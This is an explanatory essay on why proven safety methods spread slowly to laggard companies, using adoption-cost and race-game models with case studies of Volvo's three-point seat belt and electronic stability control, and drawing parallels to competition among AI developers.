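# How Safety Techniques Spread to Laggard Developers Across an Industry

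## Why a careless company may not adopt a proven safety method

When a company finds a way to make its product safer, the benefit depends largely on whether competitors adopt the method. Diffusion is the spread of a method from its first user to the rest of an industry. A leader is a company that uses a safety method early, and a laggard is one that sells a comparable product without it after others have shown that it works. Some methods reach the laggards within a few years, while others take decades or never arrive, even where nobody seriously disputes that they prevent harm.

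Artificial intelligence has the same problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More than 100 people contributed to the document, including staff of frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not get the mitigations used. This is expert judgement, and they give no count of preventable incidents. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited by Wray (2026) in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, but that total doesn't show how many were preventable, and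 wider use of AI would raise it anyway.

Bengio and colleagues call the science on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature, and say the difficulties are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. They regard standardisation and integration into applications as the largest barrier for watermarks and metadata that mark content as AI-generated. But they think effective safeguards against misuse do not yet exist for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

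A safety method must pass three stages at each company. It is available when the company can get it through a licence, a publication or a supplier. It is installed when the company has built it into the products it sells or runs. It works in use when it prevents harm under ordinary conditions, including against people who try to defeat it. Methods pass one stage and fail the next often enough to matter. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have many times failed to install safeguards on the models they run internally. A watermark that a user can remove by tampering with the file is installed but does not work in use.

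A company can also easily fool outsiders by adopting a safety method only on paper, which means announcing or documenting it without changing how products are built or released. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a company rushes drone software to market with a feature that supposedly explains the software's decisions, knowing that the explanations are misleading and serve mainly to reassure. A company that does adopt a method can also reverse the change later. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reported on an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

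### When adoption pays

A simple condition covers much of what follows. A company that looks only to its own accounts adopts a method when

C + L + P < A + S + qF

On the left, C is the cost of integrating the method, L is the licence fee, and P is the profit lost because the product performs worse or comes out later. Together they make up the safety tax, which is the money, time or product performance a company gives up to use a method. On the right, A is the losses the company itself avoids (recalls, lawsuits, damaged property), S is the profit on sales it gains by being safer, and qF is the expected penalty for not using the method, where q is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. All of these values are the company's own estimates.

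The condition does not include external harm, which is harm to people other than the company and its customers. A pedestrian's injury counts only if the pedestrian can sue the company or a regulator can fine it. Even harm to customers counts only to the extent that they can see the danger before they buy or recover money afterwards.

Suppose a safety method would cost a company $6 million a year for integration, $3 million for the licence and $4 million in lost performance, for a total safety tax of $13 million. The method would save the company $5 million a year in lawsuits and recalls. It would bring no extra sales, because buyers cannot tell which products use it, and no law requires it. The company saves $8 million a year by declining the method, even though adopting it would prevent $40 million a year in harm to third parties.

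| Change from the starting position | Safety tax | Gain to the company | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 5 | No |
| The licence becomes free | 10 | 5 | No |
| The licence is free and buyers can see the difference, worth 4 in sales | 10 | 9 | No |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of a fine of 20 for going without | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| Only a 10% chance of a fine of 100 for going without | 13 | 15 | Yes |

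A free licence reduces the gap from 8 to 5, so the company still doesn't adopt the method. Visibility to buyers nearly closes the gap, and a small expected penalty of 2 is then enough. A large penalty is enough on its own. A free licence would change the decision if integration cost 3 and performance did not suffer, because the safety tax would then be 6, and dropping the fee would bring it to 3, below the 5 that the company saves. A free licence is therefore enough when the fee is most of the obstacle, but does little when the main obstacle is redesign, testing or a worse product.

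The condition is even harder to meet for very large accidents. A company with assets of 1 billion dollars can lose at most 1 billion, even if the accident costs the public 10 billion, so A excludes the other 9 billion.

### Why methods that pay can still spread slowly

The condition describes a company that knows the method, believes the evidence and has done the calculation. The history of scurvy shows how much can go wrong before that point. Rogers (2003) recounts in *Diffusion of Innovations* that in 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day. They stayed healthy, while on the other three ships 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. In 1747 James Lind, a naval physician, ran another experiment and cured his patients in a few days with oranges and lemons. The British Navy did not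 adopt citrus until 1795, and the Board of Trade did not adopt it for merchant ships until 1865.

The Navy readily accepted new ships and guns but took 194 years to adopt citrus against scurvy. It was losing its own crews, so the delay cannot be explained by the harm falling on outsiders. Rogers points to competing remedies that each had supporters, reports from Captain Cook that did not support citrus, and Lind's lack of standing in naval medicine.

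Everett Rogers, a sociologist, gathered such cases into a general theory of how new ideas spread. In it, five attributes of an innovation, as potential adopters perceive them, help explain how fast they take it up. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, set out the definitions:

- Relative advantage is the degree to which people consider the innovation better than what came before, in money, prestige, convenience or satisfaction. The adoption condition above is roughly the money part of this.
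- Compatibility is the fit with existing values, past experience and needs. In a Peruvian village of 200 families, a two-year campaign persuaded only eleven households to boil their drinking water, and Rogers blames a local belief that boiled water is for the sick.
- Complexity is how hard the innovation is to understand and use, and it slows adoption.
- Trialability is the degree to which someone can experiment with it on a limited basis, as Lancaster did with one ship in four.
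- Observability is how visible the results are to others.

*Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, an article on cancer screening, states that the five attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variance in adoption rates. That leaves considerable room for other influences, such as who recommends the method. Lemon juice was easy to try and its results were easy to see, but it still was not adopted until somebody with authority pressed for it.

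Safety methods tend to do badly on observability in particular, because success is an accident that does not happen. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argues that preventive innovations spread rather slowly, partly because people must act now to avoid an unwanted condition in the future. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) puts low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance in the same class. There is some evidence the other way. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen expected the preventive quality of solar power, its contribution to limiting climate change, to make Finnish respondents less willing to sign up for it. In 284 survey responses, it had the opposite effect and was the strongest influence on intention. But the respondents were visitors to an electricity company's website stating intentions about a cheap contract, which is quite different from a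 manufacturer redesigning a product line.

The share of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. ORAU's *Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)*, a summary of the theory, describes adoption as slow at first and suddenly faster once the practice has spread beyond opinion leaders. In the simplest formula for such a curve, the speed of adoption is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the share of eventual adopters who already use the method. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again when few companies are left to persuade. The product is about 0.02 when s is 2% and 0.25 when s is 50%, so adoption is almost thirteen times faster at 50% than at 2%.

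The curve can mislead about the laggards because it measures progress towards a ceiling, and the formula does not require that ceiling to be the whole industry. A company that has not heard of a method will probably adopt it as its neighbours do. But a company that has calculated that the method does not pay has no reason to adopt it, however many others have, unless their adoption changes one of the terms in that calculation.

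### What competition does to the sum

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. They write that in most industries, market forces, liability law and regulation push companies from outside to make safe products. All three look weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and the developer may not understand its risks either. Much of the harm may fall on third parties. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and AI companies can relocate fairly easily.

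Askell and colleagues then add a race, in which coming first with a new system is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to place lower, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. The companies finish in much the same order as if all had been careful, but with riskier systems. In the terms used above, competition raises P, because a month's delay sets a company back more when a rival is close behind. Askell and colleagues think that drug companies avoid this outcome mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

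They present the choice as a game between two companies, an idea that formal race models develop further. Each company either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable investment in responsible development, or defects. Let a be a company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. It cooperates when

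pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

With invented payoffs of a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1. The company does better by defecting whatever it believes about its rival, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If c falls to 2, perhaps because buyers leave a company whose product is visibly less safe than its rival's, the right side becomes p + 1. With the gain from cheating reduced, the choice now depends on trust, and the company does better by cooperating if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to cooperate (p > 1/2).

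Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term, and OpenAI's 2019 summary of their paper gives examples. High trust raises p, and companies can build it by publishing what they spend on safety. Shared upside raises a. Low exposure means that a careful company loses little if others are careless. For example, electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a rival that kept using lead did them little harm. Low advantage reduces c, as with USB connectors, because a manufacturer that departs from the standard makes a product that fits almost nothing. Shared downside reduces d. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate plants and share the results within the industry.

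The solder and connector examples offer limited encouragement for AI. In both, the careless company is shut out of the market or its product fails to connect. An AI model without safeguards can still connect to other systems, and some customers may prefer it. The nuclear case is closer to AI, though Askell and colleagues suggest that the institute may owe its success to an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

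The strength of the larger argument depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants can sometimes do better by using the leader's research and waiting for clearer rules, and they say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. They model competition as a game played once, although repeated dealings give companies more chance to build trust and punish cheating. All three worked at OpenAI, and they had no data on what AI companies spend on safety.

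Later events are consistent with the argument but don't settle it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time, and name competition, profit motives and pushback from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. Companies facing a collective action problem would behave this way, but so would companies whose leaders risked little by making the statement.

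### How methods travel between companies

Several routes carry a method from leader to laggard, and they act on different terms of the adoption condition.

A royalty-free licence permits the use of a protected invention without payment, with or without other conditions, and so removes L. Open release, which means publishing a method, code or model for anyone to use without asking, can also reduce C, since competitors need not work everything out again. People who change employers or train others pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions do not convey. Industry pledges give each company some reason to trust that its rivals will show the same restraint. Standards bodies write shared technical requirements, which stay voluntary unless a law, buyer or gatekeeper enforces them. A gatekeeper is a company whose product others need to reach customers, such as a browser maker,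 and it can make a safety method a condition of access. Independent tests and audits raise S by showing buyers a difference they could not see for themselves. Law can add an expected penalty or ban the unsafe product. It can influence even a company whose customers do not care, provided that the regulator can detect the breach and the company cannot simply move elsewhere.

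## The three-point seat belt and Volvo's open patent

The three-point seat belt is the standard example of a company spreading a safety method by giving it away. It has a lap strap and a diagonal chest strap, which attach to the car at three points. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959 and, by most accounts, let every other manufacturer use the patent for free. Nearly all cars now have three-point belts, but American carmakers were still allowed to install alternatives until 1973, and most Americans did not wear a belt until states began fining them for not wearing one.

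### What Bohlin changed

Volvo built on work by the Swedish State Power Board, now called Vattenfall, which in the mid-1950s wanted to reduce the number of its employees hurt on the road. According to Vattenfall, its vehicle suppliers showed little interest in belts, arguing that they would frighten motorists. Two Vattenfall engineers then designed a single diagonal strap across the chest, which Volvo made standard on its sports models in 1958. Andreasson and Baeckstroem record in *The Seat Belt* (2000) that Vattenfall also researched a belt with both lap and diagonal straps.

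A lap belt holds the hips but lets the head and chest swing forward. A diagonal belt holds the chest, but Volvo's accident investigators found that wearers could slide under it, or fly out of the car if a door opened. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had already combined the two straps and received US patent 2,710,649 in 1955, according to Suiter Swantz IP's *Patent of the Day*. Their belt buckled in the middle, as Roth explains in *When Were Seat Belts Invented?* (2024).

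Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats at Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958, moved the point where the straps meet to a low position beside the hip. The straps join there at a buckle fixed directly to the car's structure and form a V pointing at the floor. Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, explains that the low fixed point keeps the lap strap across the strong pelvis and stops it from riding up into the soft abdomen. The wearer can also fasten the belt with one hand. In the rival Y-shaped design, which Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* (2009) traces to Griswold, a short strap connects the buckle to its anchor, so the buckle can end up too high.

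Bohlin blamed the Y-type for all the abdominal injuries that researchers had reported from three-point belts. He was defending his own invention, but he had a lot of evidence. He estimated that Volvo had investigated 50,000 accidents, about half involving belts, and had found very few abdominal injuries from belts, all minor.

Volvo's design differed so little from earlier belts that its patent was in doubt. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office recalls in *Life-saving invention* that it was unsure whether the design was new, because another three-point belt already existed.

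### What Volvo did with the patent

The Swedish patent application dates from 29 August 1958, according to DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office. According to the American record quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, Bohlin filed in the United States on 17 August 1959, and the US Patent Office issued patent 3,043,625, which he had assigned to Volvo, on 10 July 1962.

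It is much less clear when Volvo made the patent free. In its 2009 press release, Volvo Cars wrote that it "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from the American invention programme Lemelson-MIT, puts the decision around 1963, when all Volvos had front belts.

The legal form is also uncertain. Leisure Wheels, a South African motoring magazine, calls it an "open patent" that anyone could use free. *Car and Driver*, which Truth or Fiction quotes, wrote in 2019 that Volvo would neither enforce the patent nor charge royalties. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says the design was "effectively gifted" to the industry. These descriptions differ in law. A licence gives permission, a promise not to enforce leaves the patent in place, and a dedication to the public gives up the right. None of the accounts cites a licence,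 a filing or an announcement from the time.

Truth or Fiction considers the story well documented, but the oldest source it cites for the patent's free release is a press release Volvo issued fifty years later. It also traced a popular quotation explaining Volvo's motives to a 2013 article. Bohlin's 1981 history credits Volvo generously but does not mention a free patent. Competitors probably paid nothing, since Volvo has repeatedly said so and none of these accounts mentions a royalty or a lawsuit, but the date and legal form of the free release remain unproven.

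### How competitors came to fit belts

American carmakers were arguing about belts well before Bohlin's design. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, describes how Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as paid options in the mid-1950s. A pair for the front seats of a Ford cost about $30 installed. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered them, far more than the company expected.

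General Motors, the largest manufacturer, was the main opponent. Its safety engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that it would be unethical to recommend belts until someone had shown that they did not cause injuries in major collisions. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the industry never released it. But Ford's safety campaign was short-lived, and Ronan thinks its retreat set the movement back by years. Most people hurt in crashes were the carmakers' own customers, but few customers demanded belts because many believed it was safer to be thrown clear.

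AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline* and Consumer Reports supply most of the later American dates.

| Year | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Nash installs lap belts at the factory | Ronan |
| 1955–56 | Ford and Chrysler sell lap belts as options | Ronan |
| 1959 | Volvo makes Bohlin's belt standard in front seats in Scandinavia | Bohlin |
| 1961 | Wisconsin requires belts in the front seats of new cars | AAA Northeast |
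| 1963 | Volvo makes the belt standard in the United States | Volvo Cars |
| 1964 | Klippan, a Swedish belt maker, changes to Volvo's layout | Bohlin |
| 1966 | New Swedish rules in practice exclude the Y-type | Bohlin |
| 1968 | A US federal standard covers lap and shoulder belts but leaves the design open | AAA Northeast |
| 1969 models | Sweden requires three-point belts in front seats | Bohlin |
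| 1973 | The US requires integrated three-point belts in the outer front seats | Consumer Reports |
| 1974 | Germany requires belts in new cars | DPMA |
| 1989 | The US requires three-point belts in the outer rear seats | Consumer Reports |
| 2005 | The US extends the requirement to every rear seat | Consumer Reports |

Other states took smaller steps than Wisconsin. Howe reports that Connecticut, for example, passed a law in 1961 on belt anchorages in new cars. By the mid-1960s, belts were standard equipment in American cars, according to *Buckling Up*, an account by The Henry Ford museum.

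Carmakers could meet the 1968 standard without using Bohlin's three-point belt. AAA Northeast says the standard required both lap and shoulder belts in front, which many manufacturers provided as two separate belts. Consumer Reports instead says shoulder belts were compulsory only if crash tests showed a need for them, and dates the general requirement to 1972. Separate belts were less convenient, and Consumer Reports attributes the 1973 rule to how few people wore them.

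### Bohlin's study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo also gave regulators evidence. Bohlin (1967), in *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, compared belted and unbelted people in crashed Volvos, mainly of two models. Almost all the cars had belts, but people used only 26% of them on average, so the 37,511 front-seat occupants included a large unbelted group. The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on speed or type of injury. No belted person died in a crash below 60 mph, while unbelted people died at speeds as low as 12 mph, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Value of Belts* (1968).

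Three of the 51 people who died were wearing belts, according to The Press. If belts made no difference and wearers were otherwise like everyone else, about a dozen of the dead would be expected to have worn one. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few deaths.

Belt wearers differed somewhat from non-wearers, since older people used belts more and people who buckle up may also drive more carefully. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) describes how the cases were drawn from cars under guarantee that owners brought to Volvo dealers for repair. In *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (1977), Bohlin conceded that customers had often failed to mention small injuries when Volvo interviewed them. When Volvo later recorded every scratch and bruise, in a sample with more severe crashes, the average injury reduction was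 32%.

The study also compared a three-point belt with no belt at all, so it couldn't show that the design was better than other belts. The Press mentioned a British report that found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts, and in 1976 a Dutch road safety institute found no basis for preferring three-point belts to lap belts. Bohlin replied that the Dutch sample probably included many poor three-point belts.

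Bohlin believed that his 1967 paper had played "a decisive role" in the American decision to keep the shoulder belt in the new federal standard and in Australia's move around 1970 to make wearing a belt compulsory. Lemelson-MIT also credits the paper with helping to inspire the American rule. A study of this size plausibly carried weight, but one of these accounts is Bohlin's own and neither quotes a regulator.

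### Fitting a belt did not mean wearing it

Seat belts protect only the people who wear them. Nash installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, and a year later it found that only 1,000 had been used. Volvo had the same problem to a lesser degree. In Sweden, 25–30% of people in the front seats of its cars wore belts in 1965–66, six years after the belt became standard.

Volvo found that self-retracting belts raised use by 25% and a "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by 64%. By the end of 1974, about 70% of front-seat occupants in its recent models wore belts voluntarily. After Sweden made wearing them compulsory in January 1975, the figure rose to about 95%.

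In 1973 US regulators required a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up, but the public disliked it and Congress abolished the requirement the following year. Consumer Reports gives observed belt use as 19% in 1976, and AAA Northeast puts it at 11–14% in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts, with a $50 fine from January 1985, and 28 more states followed within three years. Belt use reached 58% in 1994 and 88.5% in 2015, and Roth gives 91.9% for front seats in 2023.

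Attitudes also changed over those decades, so the laws do not account for the whole increase. The effect of fines is easier to isolate in Germany, which made wearing belts compulsory in 1976 but did not fine offenders until August 1984. Use then rose from around 60% to over 90%, according to the DPMA.

Deaths do not fall in direct proportion to belt use. An official Swedish analysis attributed a fall of about 12% in car occupant deaths to the 1975 law, while Volvo calculated that severe and fatal injuries to drivers of its cars had fallen by 45%. The two figures measure different things, and many Swedes wore belts before the law. Risk compensation, in which belted drivers take more risks, could also reduce the gain.

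### Would a royalty have changed the outcome?

Bohlin wrote that three-point belts were almost entirely in Volvos until the mid-1960s. More than 60% of Swedish cars already had some kind of front belt in 1962, but the most common was Vattenfall's diagonal strap. These dates do not support the claim in Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* that the three-point belt was "very soon" in virtually every car after the company gave the patent to the world. When other manufacturers adopted three-point belts, several chose the Y-type because it was easier to install and market, even though Volvo's better design was apparently free.

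If Volvo had charged 5% of the $30 that a pair of Ford's belts cost, the licence fee (L in the adoption condition) would have been $1.50 a car. Dropping such a fee would not have persuaded General Motors, which in the 1950s opposed even belts that required no payment to Volvo. A company that wanted belts could have avoided the fee by fitting diagonal, Y-type or separate straps, as many did anyway. Licensing also doesn't necessarily stop a design from spreading. According to Autoliv's *Did you know that.....one of the pioneers in seatbelts*, a Swedish firm made Vattenfall's diagonal belt under licence, and the belt became the most common type in Sweden and Europe.

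Volvo's example may have done more than its open patent to spread the three-point belt. Bohlin thought that Volvo's making the belt standard in 1959 had a "pushing" effect on competitors and encouraged other drivers to have belts installed.

A royalty might still have slowed adoption of Volvo's belt. Klippan, whose designs Saab used, had applied for a patent on its own Y-type belt in 1957. It switched to Volvo's layout in 1964, two years before Swedish rules excluded the alternative. A fee might have persuaded it to keep the Y-type belt, which would have led to some additional abdominal injuries.

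A royalty could also have affected regulators. American patents then lasted 17 years from issue, so Volvo's had six years left when the United States required integrated belts in 1973. American manufacturers might have had to pay a foreign competitor to obey federal law, which would have given them a strong argument against the rule. No account describes regulators discussing the patent, so this is a guess. If it is right, the free patent helped mainly by making the belt easier to require by law.

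## Electronic stability control in cars

Electronic stability control (ESC) is a computer system that brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car pointed where its driver is steering. Bosch, a German parts supplier, and Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, introduced it in 1995. Since September 2011 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required it on almost all new cars and light trucks. Unlike a seat belt, ESC needs no action from the driver, so it is almost always in use in cars that have it.

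### How the system corrects a skid

In normal driving, a car turns in proportion to how far the driver turns the wheel. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007) explains that this relationship changes near the limit of the tyres' grip, at sideways accelerations above about half that of gravity on dry pavement. The driver's usual reactions are then wrong, and few people in a panic can countersteer as a professional would.

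ESC works in four steps:

1. Sensors measure the steering angle, the speed, the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis.
2. A computer works out the yaw rate the car should have. At speed v on a curve of radius r, this is v/r.
3. The computer compares the intended motion with the actual motion, 25 times a second in Bosch's system.
4. If the two differ, the system brakes one or more wheels to turn the car, and usually cuts engine power as well.

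Suppose a driver steers into a left-hand bend with a radius of 80 metres at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The car should rotate at 20/80 = 0.25 radians per second, or about 14 degrees per second. If the sensor reads 20 degrees per second, the rear is sliding outwards and the car is starting to spin, so ESC brakes the right front wheel to counter the spin. If it reads 9 degrees per second, the front is sliding and the car is turning too little, so ESC brakes the left rear wheel to turn the car into the bend.

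ESC makes ordinary steering work in more situations. The University of Iowa tested 120 drivers in a simulator, giving each three emergencies on a dry road. Drivers lost control in 50 of 180 trials without ESC and in 6 of 180 with it. In a second experiment, on a wet road, drivers lost control in 38% of trials without ESC and 2% with it, although the number of crashes did not differ significantly. ESC cannot create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. The system also doesn't help a driver who has fallen asleep.

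### From a luxury coupé to a small car

Bosch's *ESP®* traces electronic stability control (ESC), which the company calls ESP, to research in 1983 on improving antilock brakes. Bosch and Daimler-Benz at first worked separately, then formed a joint project unit in 1992. According to evo India's *Story of the Electronic Stability Program*, Toyota, Mitsubishi and BMW had also developed anti-skid systems, but without the yaw measurement that Bosch's new sensor provided. Mercedes made ESC standard on its S 600 coupé in 1995. According to Autocar Professional's *Mercedes-Benz celebrates 20 years of life-saving ESP*, ESC was at first optional on V8 versions of Mercedes's large cars.

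On 21 October 1997, a journalist from the Swedish magazine Teknikens Värld swerved the new Mercedes A-Class, a small car without ESC, as if to avoid an elk, and the car rolled over. *Anton van Zanten*, the European Patent Office's profile of one of the inventors of ESC, gives the speed as 78 km/h.

Mercedes-Benz's *Car Safety* states that the company made ESC standard on the A-Class from February 1998 and retrofitted the 18,000 cars it had already delivered, free of charge. The European Patent Office puts the number of recalled and retrofitted cars at 130,000, but Mercedes's figure is more plausible for cars already with customers, since the model had only just gone on sale. From 1999 Mercedes made ESC standard on all its model series.

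The elk test made the benefit of ESC unusually easy to see, because the public saw a car roll over without it and then saw the same model complete the manoeuvre with it. In the adoption condition, this raised S, the gain in sales from being safer. ESC had been an expensive option on high-end models, according to Gardner Business Media's *Bosch Celebrates 25 Years of Electronic Stability Control*. Putting it on a small car also undermined the argument that only luxury cars could carry it.

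Bosch and Mercedes both describe the 1997 elk test as the breakthrough for electronic stability control (ESC). In the United States, though, only 10% of model year 2003 vehicles had ESC.

### How suppliers carried ESC to competitors

Mercedes's competitors could buy ESC from suppliers instead of developing it themselves. By 2007, NHTSA had identified ten manufacturers of the system, including Bosch, Continental, Delphi, TRW, Hitachi and the Korean company Mando. Carmakers sold it under their own names, such as StabiliTrak, AdvanceTrac and Vehicle Stability Control.

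A carmaker that leads on safety may profit from keeping its method to itself, but a supplier earns more each time another carmaker buys. Suppliers also provide tacit knowledge that a free patent would not. ESC depends on proprietary software with many refinements, and engineers must adapt it to each model's brakes, tyres and suspension. A supplier that has done this for one carmaker can bring that knowledge to the next, along with the finished part.

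Large orders also lowered the cost. Bosch made its units smaller, more reliable and cheaper, and it credits rising volumes with bringing ESC to compact cars. It delivered its ten millionth unit in 2003 and had made more than 250 million by 2020. The same hardware later became the basis for automatic emergency braking.

There is no good evidence that anyone waived a patent or gave up exclusive rights. *Mercedes-Benz Blog Trivia* (2008), a weak source, records that Daimler-Benz's chief engineer filed a patent for a "control device" in 1959, but that patent would have expired long before 1995. Neither Bosch nor Mercedes-Benz mentions a waiver, a free licence or a period of exclusivity in its history of the system. Both companies describe ESC in general terms as a gift to road safety, so they would probably have mentioned giving up their rights to it. Competitors most likely paid for the invention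 in the price of the part. If there was a licence fee, it did not stop ESC from spreading, since by 2003 BMW, General Motors and Toyota were all selling models with ESC as standard.

### What the crash records showed

NHTSA estimated the effect of ESC by comparing models that had gained it as standard equipment with earlier versions of the same models. A simple count of crashes would mislead, because there might be more of the older cars on the road. The researchers therefore also counted crashes that ESC could hardly affect, such as those in which another car hit the vehicle from behind on a dry road. They calculated

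effectiveness = 1 − (x₁/x₀) / (y₁/y₀)

where x is the number of crashes that ESC might prevent, y is the number of control crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without ESC. Suppose the older version of a car had 1,000 single-vehicle crashes and 500 control crashes, and the newer one had 600 and 450. Single-vehicle crashes fell to 60% of their former number, but control crashes also fell, to 90%. The estimated effect is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or 33%.

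The main results came from police records in seven states for 1997 to 2003. The brackets give 90% confidence ranges.

| Type of crash | Reduction for cars | Reduction for light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle | 34% (20–46) | 59% (47–68) |
| Single-vehicle rollover | 71% (60–78) | 84% (75–90) |
| All crashes | 8% (5–11) | 13% (9–16) |

The single-vehicle figures exclude crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or animals. For fatal single-vehicle crashes, which the researchers took from national records, the reductions were 35% and 67%.

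The cars in the sample were mostly luxury models from a few manufacturers, and the light trucks were mostly SUVs. Their drivers may differ from people who buy cheap hatchbacks or pickups. A few models also gained traction control at the same time as ESC. But an earlier version of the study, which adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's age, gave similar results for cars. Other researchers also found large effects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, estimated that ESC prevented 41% of single-vehicle crashes, and a Japanese study estimated 35%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but careful people buying expensive cars are very unlikely to account for the whole benefit.

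The quality of the system also mattered. Early versions that could brake only the front wheels prevented about 32% of crashes in which a single car ran off the road, compared with 46% for systems that could brake all four. Buyers comparing lists of equipment could easily have missed the difference.

### The last 29% of vehicles

Carmakers were already adopting ESC quickly by the time NHTSA issued its rule in 2007. In the summer of 2006, the agency had asked seven manufacturers for their plans, and it estimated the plans of the others. The table shows the share of new light vehicles with ESC and the share the rule required.

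| Model year | Installed or planned | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10% | None |
| 2004 | 16% | None |
| 2005 | 19% | None |
| 2006 | 29% | None |
| 2007 | 42% (planned) | None |
| 2008 | 52% (planned) | None |
| 2009 | 60% (planned) | 55% |
| 2010 | 64% (planned) | 75% |
| 2011 | 71% (planned) | 95% |
| 2012 | No estimate | 100% |

The requirement applied to each manufacturer, with credits for exceeding it early and extra time for very small companies. On average, the industry's plans already met the 2009 requirement, so the rule required few changes to those plans until 2010. NHTSA had originally proposed a slower schedule of 30%, 60% and 90%, which the industry's plans would have met for two years.

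The planned share was growing more slowly by the end of the decade, which suggests that ESC might have levelled off well below 100% of vehicles. But the 71% may overstate what the market would have done alone, because Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2005 to issue a rule by April 2009, and some manufacturers may have planned for it.

NHTSA's contractor took apart the systems in ten models to estimate their cost. ESC added $111 in 2005 dollars to the cost of a vehicle that already had antilock brakes, and more than half of that was for the sensors that measure yaw and sideways acceleration. A vehicle without antilock brakes needed both systems, which cost $479, more than four times as much. In the 2011 plans, 14% of passenger cars had neither system, compared with 1% of light trucks.

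The rule would cost $985 million a year, or an average of $58 for each of 17 million vehicles. NHTSA estimated that extending ESC from 71% to 100% of vehicles would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives and prevent 46,896 to 65,801 injuries a year, once every vehicle on the road had it. The low estimate assumes that ESC helps light trucks no more than cars. Even under the least favourable assumptions, the net cost was under $450,000 for each life saved or equivalent number of injuries prevented, compared with the $3.75 million at which the agency valued preventing a death.

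Carmakers probably left out ESC, despite its benefits, because buyers did not know how much it reduced their risk or did not think about skidding when they compared prices. NHTSA suggested a different reason, that some of the benefit goes to people outside the vehicle and drivers who cause crashes rarely pay the full cost. This can't be the main reason, because most of the people ESC would save were inside the car that lacked it. In the agency's high estimate, only 437 of the 2,534 lives saved were in crashes between vehicles, and in its low estimate none were.

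### Why NHTSA required the equipment as well as a test

A regulator that wants ESC in every car can specify the parts or the result, and specifying the result usually leaves engineers more freedom. In NHTSA's test, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other at 50 mph, holding the second turn briefly before straightening the wheel. One second after the steering ends, the yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating) must have fallen to 35% of its peak or less, and after 1.75 seconds to 20% or less. A car that barely responded to the steering wheel could meet those limits, so the test also requires most vehicles to move at least 1.83 metres sideways within 1.07 seconds of the first turn.

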